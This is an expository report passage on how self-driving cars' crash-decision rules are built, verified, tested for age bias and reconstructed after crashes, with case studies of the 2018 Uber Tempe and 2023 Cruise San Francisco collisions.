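Examples of human decisions are scarcest in the situations where a crash-decision rule matters most. Bagnell notes that even expert drivers may never have met a vehicle coming the wrong way down a motorway, and may handle it badly. Recordings of real crashes mostly capture reflexes. This weakens Elluswamy's claim about values, because a driver's swerve in the last half-second is poor evidence of what she would choose after reflection.

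Networks also learn drivers' bad habits. Urmson (2024), in *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, points out that people commonly roll through stop signs. If 60 per cent of recorded drivers do this, a network that always selects the most probable behaviour will do it every time.

Tesla once wrote the same habit into its software as a rule. Econlife (2022) reports that Tesla programmed 53,822 cars to pass stop signs without stopping if they were moving at less than 5.6 mph and detected nobody nearby. American regulators objected, and Tesla disabled the function with a software update. Because the rule specified a speed and other conditions, the regulators could identify exactly what Tesla had to remove. If a network had learned the habit from examples, Tesla would have had to retrain the network or block the behaviour with separate code, then check whether the habit had gone.

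### In the reward

Developers can also penalise a network during training when it breaks a rule. Waymo trains its driver this way in simulation. The penalty discourages violations but does not rule them out, because training improves the average reward over many situations.

Suppose a network loses 1,000 points for swerving into an uninvolved road user, but the chance to do so arises only once in ten million simulated trips. Breaking the rule every time then lowers the average score by 0.0001 points a trip. Slightly smoother braking that gains 0.001 points a trip has ten times the effect on the average. Developers can train the network on the rare case more often, as Li and Okhrin did with EthicAR, or raise the penalty. Either way, they have to choose a number, as they would for a cost function.

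The reward may also be learned. Aurora's software proposes many behaviours, scores them and follows the best. The company learns the scores by fitting a function that makes expert drivers' choices the most probable. Where it lacks good recordings of expert driving, people label one option in a virtual test as better than another, much as the raters did for the Ethical Decision Head. Because a learned reward is another trained model, someone has to test it, whereas an auditor can check a written penalty by reading it.

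### In an outside filter

A filter, such as Waymo's validation layer, enforces rules at runtime on each trajectory the network proposes. Aurora builds its firm rules, which it calls invariants, into the system that proposes and scores behaviours. The software never proposes a manoeuvre that a truck physically can't perform, and it enforces more complex requirements, including the one about new collisions, when it ranks the proposals.

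This placement gives the strongest guarantee, because the rule always holds if the car has perceived the scene correctly, the filter works and at least one trajectory passes. Those conditions are most likely to fail just before a crash. Aurora's rule also needs a threshold. If the truck has a 90 per cent chance of hitting the car ahead and a swerve has a 2 per cent chance of hitting someone else, an engineer must decide whether 2 per cent counts as causing a new collision.

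A filter could catch some failures that remain after training. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*, reports a driver's account of a Tesla that failed to stop at an active railway crossing and nearly drove into a train. One driver's account doesn't establish the cause. A rule against entering an active crossing would have stopped the car if its software had recognised the signals, but not if it had missed them.

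Engineers can write such a rule only if the software represents the things the rule mentions. As Bagnell puts it, a ban on leaving the roadway requires a meaningful notion of "roadway". Alongside its learned signals, Waymo's model produces explicit objects and road layouts, partly so that the company can check trajectories against them. Tesla's network can drive without an explicit list of objects, although Elluswamy says it can be prompted to output objects, traffic lights and road boundaries. A filter could use those outputs, but they might not match the information the network used to steer.

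Urmson predicts that companies with pure end-to-end systems will have to add code to enforce rules such as stopping at stop signs. Aurora benefits from this argument because it sells the alternative, but its approach does give auditors a list of rules to inspect. Waymo's AI-based layer is harder to assess because a model trained to detect trajectories that risk a collision will sometimes be wrong.

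### In a test

Developers can leave the network unchanged and refuse to release it if it breaks a rule in testing. Tesla reruns old failures with each new network. In one of Elluswamy's examples, an earlier version passed too close to a pedestrian who emerged from behind a car, and a newer one moved over much sooner. Tesla can also alter a recording so that another vehicle cuts across the car's path. Waymo uses a model called the Critic to flag poor driving on the road and in simulation. Waymo then generates better alternatives as training data, and releases the new version only after finding no unreasonable risk under its safety framework.

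Passing a test is evidence about one version of the software in the situations tested. If a network completes n independent, randomly chosen runs without breaking a rule, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 for that kind of situation would therefore take about 3,000 clean runs, and the result would still depend on how accurately the simulator represents real driving. Retraining to fix one fault can change other behaviour, so the developer would have to repeat the runs for the next version.

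The tester can also miss the same problems as the driver. Waymo says its driver would risk "grading its own homework" without a good Critic, but the company builds the driver, the simulator and the Critic from the same underlying model. If that model represents people in wheelchairs poorly, the driver may pass too close to them and the Critic may not flag the error.

For some rules, such as the ban on personal weighting, only testing can show whether a learned planner complies. A filter checks one trajectory at a time, and a swerve towards an adult looks the same whether or not the network gave weight to the adult's age. The test needed is a paired test, which runs the same crash again with only the person's age changed.

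## Testing the rules before a car is approved

Before a self-driving car goes on sale, an outside examiner can check its crash-decision rules by mathematical proof, in simulation or on a test track. A proof covers every situation in a model of the decision-making software, but it holds only if the software receives correct information. Simulations and track tests run the real software, but only in the situations someone chose. The examiner's options depend on whether the manufacturer provides its code, a simulator or just a finished car.

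### Checking every case

A model checker is a program that works through every state another program can reach and tests whether a stated property always holds. If the property fails, the checker returns the steps that led to the failure.

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) applies model checking to software that uses an ethical policy to choose between plans, using an uncrewed aircraft as the example. The policy applies only in exceptional circumstances, according to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018). In those circumstances, a planning system proposes several plans, each already labelled with the ethical principles it would violate.

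Under the policy for emergency landings, the worst violation is harm to people, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. The aircraft has up to four places to land: an empty field, an empty public road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. The researchers checked every combination of available sites and proved that the aircraft violates a principle only when every other available plan is worse under the policy. For example, it lands on the road only if it can't use the empty field.

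A person could check four landing sites by hand, but the number of cases grows quickly. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, studied a robot that tries to stop people from walking into a hole. A simulator predicts whether each action would lead to a fall or a collision, for a human or for the robot. Each of four actions can have any mix of these four outcomes, which gives 16⁴, or 65,536, combinations. The model checker covered them all and proved that the robot selects an action with a predicted human fall only when the simulator predicts one for every other action too.

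The researchers also put the robot in a simulated five-by-five grid with two humans and a hole. One of the humans fell into the hole 71.9 per cent of the time. The robot's first move took it to the far corner, close to its goal, so the hole was between it and that human when the danger appeared. The ethical ranking worked as intended, but the robot's ordinary route planning had already put it where it could not help.

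In *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (2013), Fisher, Dennis and Webster aim to prove only that the software never deliberately chooses an option that its own information shows to be unsafe. The proof would still hold if a car swerved into a cyclist its sensors had missed. They leave the control systems and hardware to other kinds of analysis and testing.

### Correct software with the wrong rules

Proving that software follows its rules doesn't show that the rules are good. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe a smart home that should evacuate people during a fire at night. They gave it the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. They scored having the lights on as slightly bad (−1), because it uses electricity, and people being safe as good (+10). People needed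 the lights to find their way out, so the lights were a bad means to a good end, and the house did not evacuate anyone.

The rules had looked straightforward, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved them. A car with the same principle and a small penalty for crossing a solid line might not cross the line even to avoid a pedestrian. To catch such errors, an examiner has to specify situations with an obvious right answer and check that the software gives it. This doesn't help with disputed cases, such as the choice between five pedestrians and one.

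### Formal Raising

Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, propose using formal ethical rules throughout an AI system's development, so that the results of checks also guide its training. They demonstrate the reasoning with a short C program. Each possible action comes with a list of yes-or-no answers, such as whether it endangers human life or involves a lie. The program compares actions by their number of violations at the highest priority level, and uses lower levels only to break ties. It treats non-discrimination as a strict rule, and rejects an action that breaks it whenever another action breaks no strict rule.

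The paper offers worked examples rather than a machine-checked theorem, and it is not about cars. Drechsler and Plump state that any guarantee from their approach would be relative to the chosen rules and the "world model", the software's description of the situation. If that description is wrong, correct reasoning can still produce a bad decision.

The yes-or-no answers would be a serious limitation for a car because they can't represent probabilities or numbers of people. Hitting five pedestrians and hitting one would each count as a single violation of the rule protecting life. If the two actions also matched on every other rule, the program would report a tie. A car on the road would still have to take one of the two actions, but an examiner could use the ties to find cases the rules don't settle.

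The strict rule against discrimination has a different problem. The program needs someone to specify whether an action discriminates, but with a learned planner, the examiner is still trying to find that out.

### What a proof assumes about perception

The aircraft proof assumes correct labels on the plans, and the robot proof assumes correct predictions from the simulator. The traffic rules in *Mind the Gaps* assume correct sensor readings. For a car, the equivalent assumption is that the software has found every relevant person and estimated their position and movement well enough.

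Engineers can weaken this assumption with a perception contract, which *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes. The contract specifies a set of possible readings for each true situation. For example, if a pedestrian is 20 metres away, the reading might be from 18 to 22 metres. A proof can then cover every reading in that range, but someone still has to show that the real sensors stay within it, including in rain and at night.

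*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) narrows the problem to errors that would change the car's decision. Its method places imaginary objects in the scene to find where an unseen object would change the planner's action, so that the car can examine those places more carefully. The car is then guaranteed to take the right action if its planner and perception system meet certain conditions. The planner conditions hold exactly for two classes of planner. The perception conditions hold only approximately on real images, and the car does not check them while driving.

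Model checking has also found faults in a commercial planner. In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, König, Heinzemann and colleagues examined the software that selects manoeuvres in a motorway driving system from Bosch and Cariad, Volkswagen's software company. Their tools converted its C++ code into a logical model and combined this with a model of three-lane traffic. Each second, every other car in the model can have any of 15 accelerations, so five cars over five seconds have more than 10²⁹ possible combinations, far too many to simulate one by one. The checker uses logical formulas to cover whole groups of cases at once, and found two safety-relevant faults in versions still under development.

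The traffic model assumes perfect sensors. It also leaves out traffic so hostile that the car could not avoid a collision by staying in its lane and braking immediately. Leaving out that traffic helps developers find the car's own mistakes, but it also excludes the unavoidable crashes that a crash-decision rule is for. According to *Artifact for "Towards Safe Autonomous Driving"*, the researchers checked whether any "blamable crash" could occur. An examiner of crash-decision rules would have to put the hostile traffic back and check a different property, such as whether the car ever hits a person to avoid hitting an object.

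Proofs are much harder for learned planners. Dennis and Fisher wrote in 2024 that formal verification of purely learned ethical systems might be beyond current methods, and Drechsler and Plump consider it unrealistic to verify arbitrary internals of large language models. An examiner could still prove that a filter with written rules blocks every forbidden trajectory if the filter's information is correct. The examiner has to rely on tests for the network itself.

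### Choosing the simulated cases

Testers often start by describing a situation in words, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. They then give each quantity a range, which might be 30 to 50 km/h for the car's speed, 1 to 3 m/s for the pedestrian's, and 10 to 40 metres for the distance between them. One value from each range makes a test case that a simulator can repeat. Ten values for each of six quantities would give a million cases, so testers usually run only a sample.

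If testers draw cases in proportion to how often they occur in traffic, the share of failures estimates the failure rate on the road. But nearly all the cases will be uneventful. A search program can find faults faster by adjusting the values in a case to bring it closer to a collision. Testers can also replay a model checker's counterexamples in a simulator, as König and colleagues did. Both methods look for failures deliberately, so the share of failures among these cases doesn't estimate the rate on the road.

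Before approving a car, an examiner should search for cases where its crash-decision rules rate two options as almost equally good. In such a case, a small shift in one estimate could change the Munich planner's choice between a cyclist and a barrier. The examiner should also keep some cases secret, since a developer could train a network on a published list until it passes.

### Scoring trajectories against human reasons

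Some test cases have no agreed right answer. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, propose scoring a trajectory by how well it serves the reasons of the people it affects. Their example is a car behind a cyclist who is riding at 5 km/h on a road where solid lines forbid overtaking. No traffic is coming the other way. A policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants space and doesn't want a car following for long. The score is:

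S = B × (w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃)

S₁, S₂ and S₃ measure from 0 to 1 how well the trajectory suits each person, averaged over its duration. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1. B is a "balance" factor that is 1 when the weights are equal and 0 when anyone's weight is zero.

The researchers compared staying behind the cyclist with overtaking and leaving a small, medium or large gap. With equal weights, overtaking with a small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Small changes in the weights could change which option came first.

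Even with equal weights, the formulas behind S₂ and S₃ set a trade-off between delay and space. Each second of waiting beyond the driver's patience multiplies the driver's score at that moment by about 0.82, and each metre of missing clearance multiplies the cyclist's score by the same factor. In effect, one second of delay counts as much as one metre of space. Following also lowers the cyclist's score, so waiting is penalised twice. The scores contain no estimate of the probability of a collision or the harm it would do.

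The balance factor, B, depends only on the weights, so it multiplies every trajectory's score by the same number and can't change which trajectory wins, unless it is zero and they all tie. With weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the total score would be very low, but the policymaker's preference would still almost always determine the winner. An examiner can use B to spot lopsided weights, but including it in the score doesn't protect the cyclist.

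Suryana and colleagues suggest that approval authorities could use the framework without access to a manufacturer's source code. An authority could publish its own weights and formulas, then score the car's trajectory against the alternatives. It could also infer which weights would explain the car's choice. The separate scores for each person are probably more useful than the total, because they show who gained and who lost.

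### A paired test for age

Scoring, like a filter, evaluates one trajectory at a time, so an examiner needs a paired test to detect a breach of the ban on personal weighting. Suppose a lorry drops steel beams just ahead of a car that can't stop in time, and there is one person on each side of the road. The examiner runs the scene with an adult on the right, then again with a child there, and compares the car's trajectories.

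For the comparison to be fair, the examiner should:

1. Draw the scenes at random from ranges fixed in advance.
2. Start both runs at the same position and speed, with matching sensor data from the preceding seconds. Otherwise, a car that had lawfully slowed down for a child at the kerb would enter the emergency more slowly, and its trajectory would differ for that reason.
3. Change only the features that suggest age, such as the face and body proportions. The person's height, position, movement and clothing, and the lighting, stay the same.
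4. Decide in advance what counts as a difference, such as steering towards the other person, passing more than 20 centimetres closer, or hitting someone at a speed more than 2 km/h higher.
5. Run some scenes twice with no change, to measure how much the trajectory varies by chance.

Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on language models in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026). They took written descriptions of 3,157 street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross and removed any mention of gender. They then added personal characteristics and asked whether the car should stop. Qwen-3, a small open model, chose to stop in 92 per cent of scenes when the text gave no gender, but in only 61 per cent when the pedestrian was female. Adding that detail must therefore have changed the answer in at least 31 per cent of scenes.

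Qwen-3 stopped for only 10 per cent of pedestrians described as paralysed. This figure is harder to interpret because the scenes came from photographs of people who were probably walking, so adding "paralysed" may have made some descriptions contradictory. GPT-4o stopped nearly every time and showed only small differences. None of these general-purpose models was driving a car, but the results show that a model can react to a personal characteristic even when no rule requires it to.

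Matching pairs of images are harder to make. Yoldas and colleagues did not have photographs that differed only in the pedestrian, so they asked the image models to guess each pedestrian's characteristics and compared the stopping decisions across those guesses. They acknowledge that this test is weaker because other things in the scene can influence the result.

Examiners could use edited images to test a car's rules. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes software that adds a pedestrian to a front-camera image or removes one, and *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) measures how a learned planner's trajectory changes when the researchers alter a pedestrian or the lighting. Examiners could extend these methods to vary a pedestrian's apparent age. But if a car also uses lidar, the edited image has to match the lidar data, so a full simulator may be easier.

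### What 3,000 matching pairs establish

The limit of about 3/n for n clean test runs also applies to matching pairs. If an examiner finds no difference in 3,000 independent pairs, the 95 per cent upper limit on the true rate of differences is about 0.1 per cent. At that rate, the chance of 3,000 matching pairs in a row is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5 per cent. One difference would raise the limit to about 0.16 per cent.

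The pairs have to be independent. If the examiner makes 100 slight variations of each of 30 scenes, the 3,000 pairs may contain little more information than 30 pairs. In the worst case, the upper limit is 9.5 per cent.

The limit also applies only to the kinds of scene that the examiner sampled. A test with no scenes in snow, for example, provides no evidence about how the car decides in snow. A test can also miss rare scenes. If the car always favours adults at unlit bus stops, and these make up 1 in 10,000 of the scenes, there is a 74 per cent chance that 3,000 pairs include none of them.

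When some pairs differ, the direction of the differences matters. If 40 pairs differ and the child does worse in 20 of them, chance is a plausible explanation. If the child does worse in 36, chance is a very unlikely explanation, since 40 tosses of a fair coin would give a result that lopsided less than once in a million attempts. Even one difference needs an explanation if it recurs every time the examiner repeats the pair, because the legal ban does not allow even a 0.1 per cent tolerance.

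### When a difference may be lawful

Real children differ from adults in height and in how they move, and a planner may have good reasons to respond to both. In 1.5 seconds, a child running at 3 m/s covers 4.5 metres and an adult walking at 1.4 m/s covers 2.1 metres, so the car should choose a different trajectory for each. The examiner can separate the effects of height and movement by changing one at a time.

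| Feature changed | Likely meaning if the trajectory changes |
|---|---|
| None | Random variation |
| Walking or running speed | The car predicts a different position, which is normally lawful |
| Height | The car may see the person later or expect a different injury, and the law is unclear |
| Apparent age | The car may be weighting people by age or detecting them unequally |

Height is the difficult case because a low wall can hide a short person, and a bumper strikes a child higher on the body than an adult. If a car steers differently depending on a person's height, the manufacturer would have to show that the reason is visibility or the person's likely movement, since steering based on estimated fragility might breach the ban.

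### Detectors that miss children

Even if a planner has no age variable, a short delay in detecting children can put them at much greater risk. Suppose someone steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. If the car detects the person immediately, responds in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 19 metres. If it detects a child 0.3 seconds later, it hits the child at about 26 km/h.

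In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on street images they had labelled by age and gender. They labelled only people at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed.

| | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight detectors | 23.75% | 43.89% |
| Average by day | 18.80% | 41.25% |
| Average by night | 37.72% | 63.20% |
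| Faster R-CNN, one of the best detectors | 5.24% | 26.06% |

Faster R-CNN missed far fewer people than the average detector, but it still missed children about five times as often as adults. The average differences by gender and skin tone were much smaller, at 1.19 and 0.44 percentage points, and neither was statistically significant. At night, however, the eight detectors missed 36.57 per cent of women and 33.20 per cent of men, and the gap was significant for six of them.

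The images contained 19,524 labelled adults but only 591 children. The percentages for night imply that just 71 of those children appeared in the dark, so the night figure for children is imprecise. Even so, every detector missed children more often than adults, both by day and by night. Brandao (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, had already found higher miss rates for children in all 24 of the best-performing methods he examined. He suggested that this was because children are rare in the data, look small in images and move in more varied ways.

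These were public research detectors working on single images. A car takes many images a second and may also have lidar and radar, so the figures are not failure rates for cars on the road. They are still a good reason for an examiner to ask for a manufacturer's own results by age. Even if a detector missed 5 per cent of both children and adults in a test, the examiner would need roughly 2,600 of each to rule out a gap of more than one percentage point.

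A later study, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), tested whether detection varied with a person's pose and with which parts of the body were hidden. It covered eight detectors, including three versions of the newer YOLOv12. Hiding the lower body reduced detection more than hiding the head or upper body. Cascade R-CNN missed the fewest people and had the smallest bias across the features studied. But a detector of the same name missed 5.12 per cent of adults and 26.57 per cent of children in Li and colleagues' tests, so fairness by pose does not guarantee fairness by age.

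An examiner can find out whether perception or planning causes a difference in a paired test. The simulator first supplies full sensor data, then bypasses perception and gives the planner a correct list of objects. If the difference disappears with the correct list, perception is the likely cause. This method may not be possible with an end-to-end network.

### Code, a simulator or only the car

An examiner with access to the code can read hard constraints, rankings and thresholds, and can sometimes prove that the software enforces them. In a cost function, she can check whether people outside the car are given at least as much weight as its occupants. Code access is less useful for a learned planner, which may respond to people's ages without having a variable for age.

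A simulator that runs the manufacturer's software lets the examiner test thousands of pairs and estimate hidden weights without seeing the code. Suppose hitting a wall carries a risk of 0.2 to the car's one passenger, and the alternative is to hit a pedestrian. The examiner gradually raises the risk to the pedestrian until the car chooses the wall. If it switches at 0.2, it seems to weight the two people equally. If it switches only at 0.4, it seems to give the passenger twice the weight, which the law forbids. The more her risk estimates differ from the car's, the less accurate this result is.

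An examiner who has only the finished car can measure its movements on a track, using dummies for people. This tests the real sensors, brakes and tyres, and works well for following distances, clearance from cyclists and braking for a child-sized dummy. It is too slow for finding rare differences, since 3,000 pairs of runs at ten minutes a run would take 1,000 hours. Sixty pairs would take 20 hours, but finding no difference among them would still leave an upper limit of almost 5 per cent on the rate of differences.

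| Rule | Code | Simulator | Finished car only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance and braking | Can prove that a written filter enforces it, if perception is correct | Can test many cases | Can measure it directly in a few cases |
| People before property | Can read the ranking and thresholds | Can stage many conflicts | Can stage a few conflicts with dummies |
| Occupants not ranked above outsiders | Can read the weights, if they exist | Can estimate the weights from the car's choices | Can find only large imbalances |
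| No weighting by personal characteristics | Can find an explicit variable, but not a learned pattern | Can run thousands of paired tests | Can run a small number of paired tests |
| Equal detection | Can test the detector on labelled images | Can test it on simulated sensor data | Can test real sensors with dummies of different sizes |

A manufacturer that wants to keep its code secret could give the examiner a simulator containing a sealed copy of the software. The examiner would need to confirm that the cars run the same version, for instance by comparing digital fingerprints of the files. She should also repeat some of the simulated cases on a track, because the simulator may make people easier to detect than they are on real streets.

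## Reconstructing a decision after a crash

Unlike an examiner, who can run thousands of hypothetical crashes before approving a car, an investigator has only one real crash and the evidence that survives it. Damage, marks on the road and witnesses help to establish how the vehicles moved. So does the event data recorder, which stores data such as a vehicle's speed, braking and steering shortly before and during a crash. But to learn why an automated driving system (ADS) chose its trajectory, the investigator needs the software's internal data, which the manufacturer usually controls.

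### What the EU requires a car to record

The European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426, which also contains the EU's crash clauses, lists 17 kinds of event that an ADS must record while it is switched on. They include the start and end of an emergency operation, a detected collision, a failure, a request to a remote operator, and the start of a manoeuvre to stop the car safely. For each event, the ADS stores the date, time, position, software version and, "as appropriate", the reason.

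The data must survive a severe impact and a loss of power, and the manufacturer must protect them against tampering. Investigators can use the car's standard diagnostic port to download the ordinary crash data and the events of at least the last 30 seconds before the crash. To protect privacy, the download leaves out the date and anything that identifies the vehicle or its owner.

The regulation requires times only to the nearest second and accepts an error of one second either way. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in a second, which can be the difference between stopping and hitting someone. The record must still keep events with the same timestamp in the order they happened.

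Suppose a car with the Munich planner steers into the barrier to avoid both the pedestrian and the cyclist. The required record would answer only some of an investigator's questions:

| Question | Required record | Data that would answer it fully |
|---|---|---|
| When did the emergency begin? | To within about a second | Times in hundredths of a second |
| Which software was driving? | Yes | The same |
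| Whom had the car detected? | No | The list of objects, with confidence levels |
| What did it expect them to do? | No | Predicted paths and their probabilities |
| What else could it have done? | No | The trajectories it rejected |
| Why did it prefer the barrier? | At most a general reason | Each person's estimated risk, and the weights |

A car that never detected a cyclist could hit the same barrier and leave the same record as a car that had compared the risk to her with the risk to its passengers.

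The software version partly fills this gap. An investigator can get that version's weights and limits from the manufacturer, or rerun the software on the crash. But a rerun needs the original sensor data, which the regulation does not require the car to keep.

### The ethical black box

In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box", a robot's equivalent of an aircraft flight recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) explains that the box would also store the internal states of the robot's ethical reasoning in the moments before an accident. Investigators could then discover "exactly why" the robot made a wrong decision and recommend changes.

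A planner with a cost function can realistically record every trajectory it compares, because the records take little storage. Suppose the planner compares 25 trajectories ten times a second and stores 100 numbers for each, such as the risk to every person nearby. Thirty seconds of driving then produce 7,500 trajectories and about 3 megabytes of data. In the same time, eleven two-megapixel cameras, each taking ten images a second, produce about 20 gigabytes of uncompressed data.

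A learned planner may have no rejected trajectories or weights to store. The box could store the network's input and output instead, and an investigator could rerun the network with one feature of the scene changed, as in a paired test. That would show which features affected the choice, but not "exactly why" the planner made it. If the car also has a validation layer, the box could store each trajectory the layer blocked and the limit that the trajectory broke.

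*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard for a data recorder. The standard covers sensor data, the robot's movements and its control decisions, and it applies to near misses as well as accidents. It was written for social robots, but cars also need a common format so that investigators don't have to learn a new one for each manufacturer.

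The researchers have also practised using the recorder. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), volunteers acted out an accident involving a wearable robot. Other volunteers interviewed the wearer and the witnesses, then compared their accounts with the recorder's log to work out what had happened, why, and how to prevent it happening again.

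Winfield also led the work on IEEE 7001, a transparency standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2021. It defines levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5, with separate scales for users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. The separate scales matter because a car could explain every manoeuvre to its passengers on a screen and still keep no log for an investigator. The standard does not specify which level a car must reach, but each level is a testable requirement, so a regulator could demand a particular level for investigators and let the manufacturer choose the technology.

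Detailed records create problems besides the need for storage. Camera images show bystanders who never agreed to appear in them, and logged weights can reveal trade secrets. A log of rejected trajectories could also become evidence in court, where a family might learn that the software had computed a trajectory that would have spared their relative and rejected it. This legal risk gives manufacturers a reason to log less or to design software that evaluates fewer options, so they are unlikely to adopt a full ethical black box unless regulators require one.

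### Tempe: a second without emergency braking

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame. Uber gave the agency the automated driving system's data from the whole trip and a playback of what the sensors had detected.

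The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). The ADS then reclassified her several times, as "vehicle", "bicycle" or "other". With each change it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it kept predicting that she would stay where she was or move along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

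With 1.2 seconds left, the ADS determined that the pedestrian was in the car's path and that it could no longer steer around her. It then began what Uber called "action suppression". For one second, or until the human operator took over, it held back from braking while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The operator got no alert when the delay began. She had been looking down towards where she had put her phone, and looked up about a second before the impact.

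After that second, if braking within set limits could still prevent the collision, the ADS would brake as hard as those limits allowed. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to make the collision less severe. The limits capped deceleration at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to the maximum allowed.

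The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from the woman when the ADS recognised the emergency. Ignoring the time the brakes need to respond, other rules would have had roughly these results:

| Response with 1.2 seconds left | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Brake at once, within both limits | 30 to 35 mph |
| Brake at once at 7 m/s², with no limit on build-up | 17 mph |
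| Brake at once with all the tyres' grip (0.92 g, or 9 m/s²) | Stops just short of her |

Removing the delay alone would therefore have achieved little. The limit on how fast braking could build up mattered more, though it sounds like a comfort setting.

Each setting balances the safety of a person on the road against the risks of braking needlessly. Suppose braking at once prevents a harm of 0.5 if the hazard is real, and a needless emergency stop carries a risk of 0.001, mainly from a car behind. Braking at once then lowers the total risk whenever the chance of a real hazard is above about 0.2 per cent. A delay makes sense only if nearly every alarm is false or someone else is reliably ready to brake, and Uber relied on the operator to do that.

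The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and linked several contributing factors to Uber's poor safety culture. It also found that Uber's rule against emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads. Uber later changed its software to brake as hard as its limits allow in such cases, and to keep the record of an object's earlier movements when its classification changes. Like Uber's original rule, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety has a gap for unavoidable collisions.

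Volvo had built the car with its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's ADS was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that, with its system on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors.

A record of the kind the EU requires would have included the emergency and the collision but none of the changing classifications. Investigators learned the purpose of the one-second delay from Uber, because they could not determine it even from the full log. Volvo's control modules had separately recorded the car's movements, so investigators could check some of Uber's data against those records, and the two sets agreed.

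### San Francisco: a rule to pull over

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. It published both reports in a filing with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the reports' scattered timelines and draws safety lessons from them.

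The woman was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan had just got a green light and were approaching her in adjacent lanes. While she crossed the Cruise car's lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be clear in time. She cleared the lane, but oncoming traffic then made her stop in front of the Nissan.

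| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.5 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The ADS orders braking and steering, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again to pull over, dragging her |
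| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds makes the ADS stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, about 6 metres further on |

Cruise had written a rule for what the car should do after a collision. The ADS estimated how severe the collision was, partly from the kind of object and which side of the car it had hit. The car should have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. But the ADS classified the impact as a side collision, for which the rule prescribed a milder response, pulling over to the outermost lane. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors that tracked objects for this purpose could detect only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane.

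The car was already in the outermost lane, so it could have stayed there even under the milder response. But a lane edge was mislabelled in its map, so the ADS determined that it had further to go. The ADS was also no longer tracking the woman as a pedestrian, but Exponent found that this did not affect the response, because the rule treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible person.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that contributed. The rule worked as written, but the information it used about the collision and the road was wrong. The woman's legs were visible to one of the car's side cameras throughout, yet the ADS detected them only briefly and never classified them. The car stopped dragging her because her body resisted the wheels' motion and the car's fault monitoring reacted to the difference in wheel speeds. Otherwise, the car might have continued for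 up to 100 feet (30 metres).

The rule was meant to get a damaged or confused car out of traffic. Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of Cruise cars for blocking streets may have encouraged the company to move them quickly. He would not let a car move after a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone underneath. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds and could see and hear the collision, but by then the car was already pulling over. Requiring the car to wait briefly for their decision could have prevented the dragging.

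The European Commission's regulation does not clearly require such a wait. After an accident, the ADS must aim to stop and then carry out a manoeuvre that leaves the car stationary in a safe condition. It may not resume normal driving until its own checks or a human operator confirm that the car is in a safe state. A manufacturer could argue that pulling over is part of the required manoeuvre rather than a return to normal driving.

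### Could the car have avoided her?

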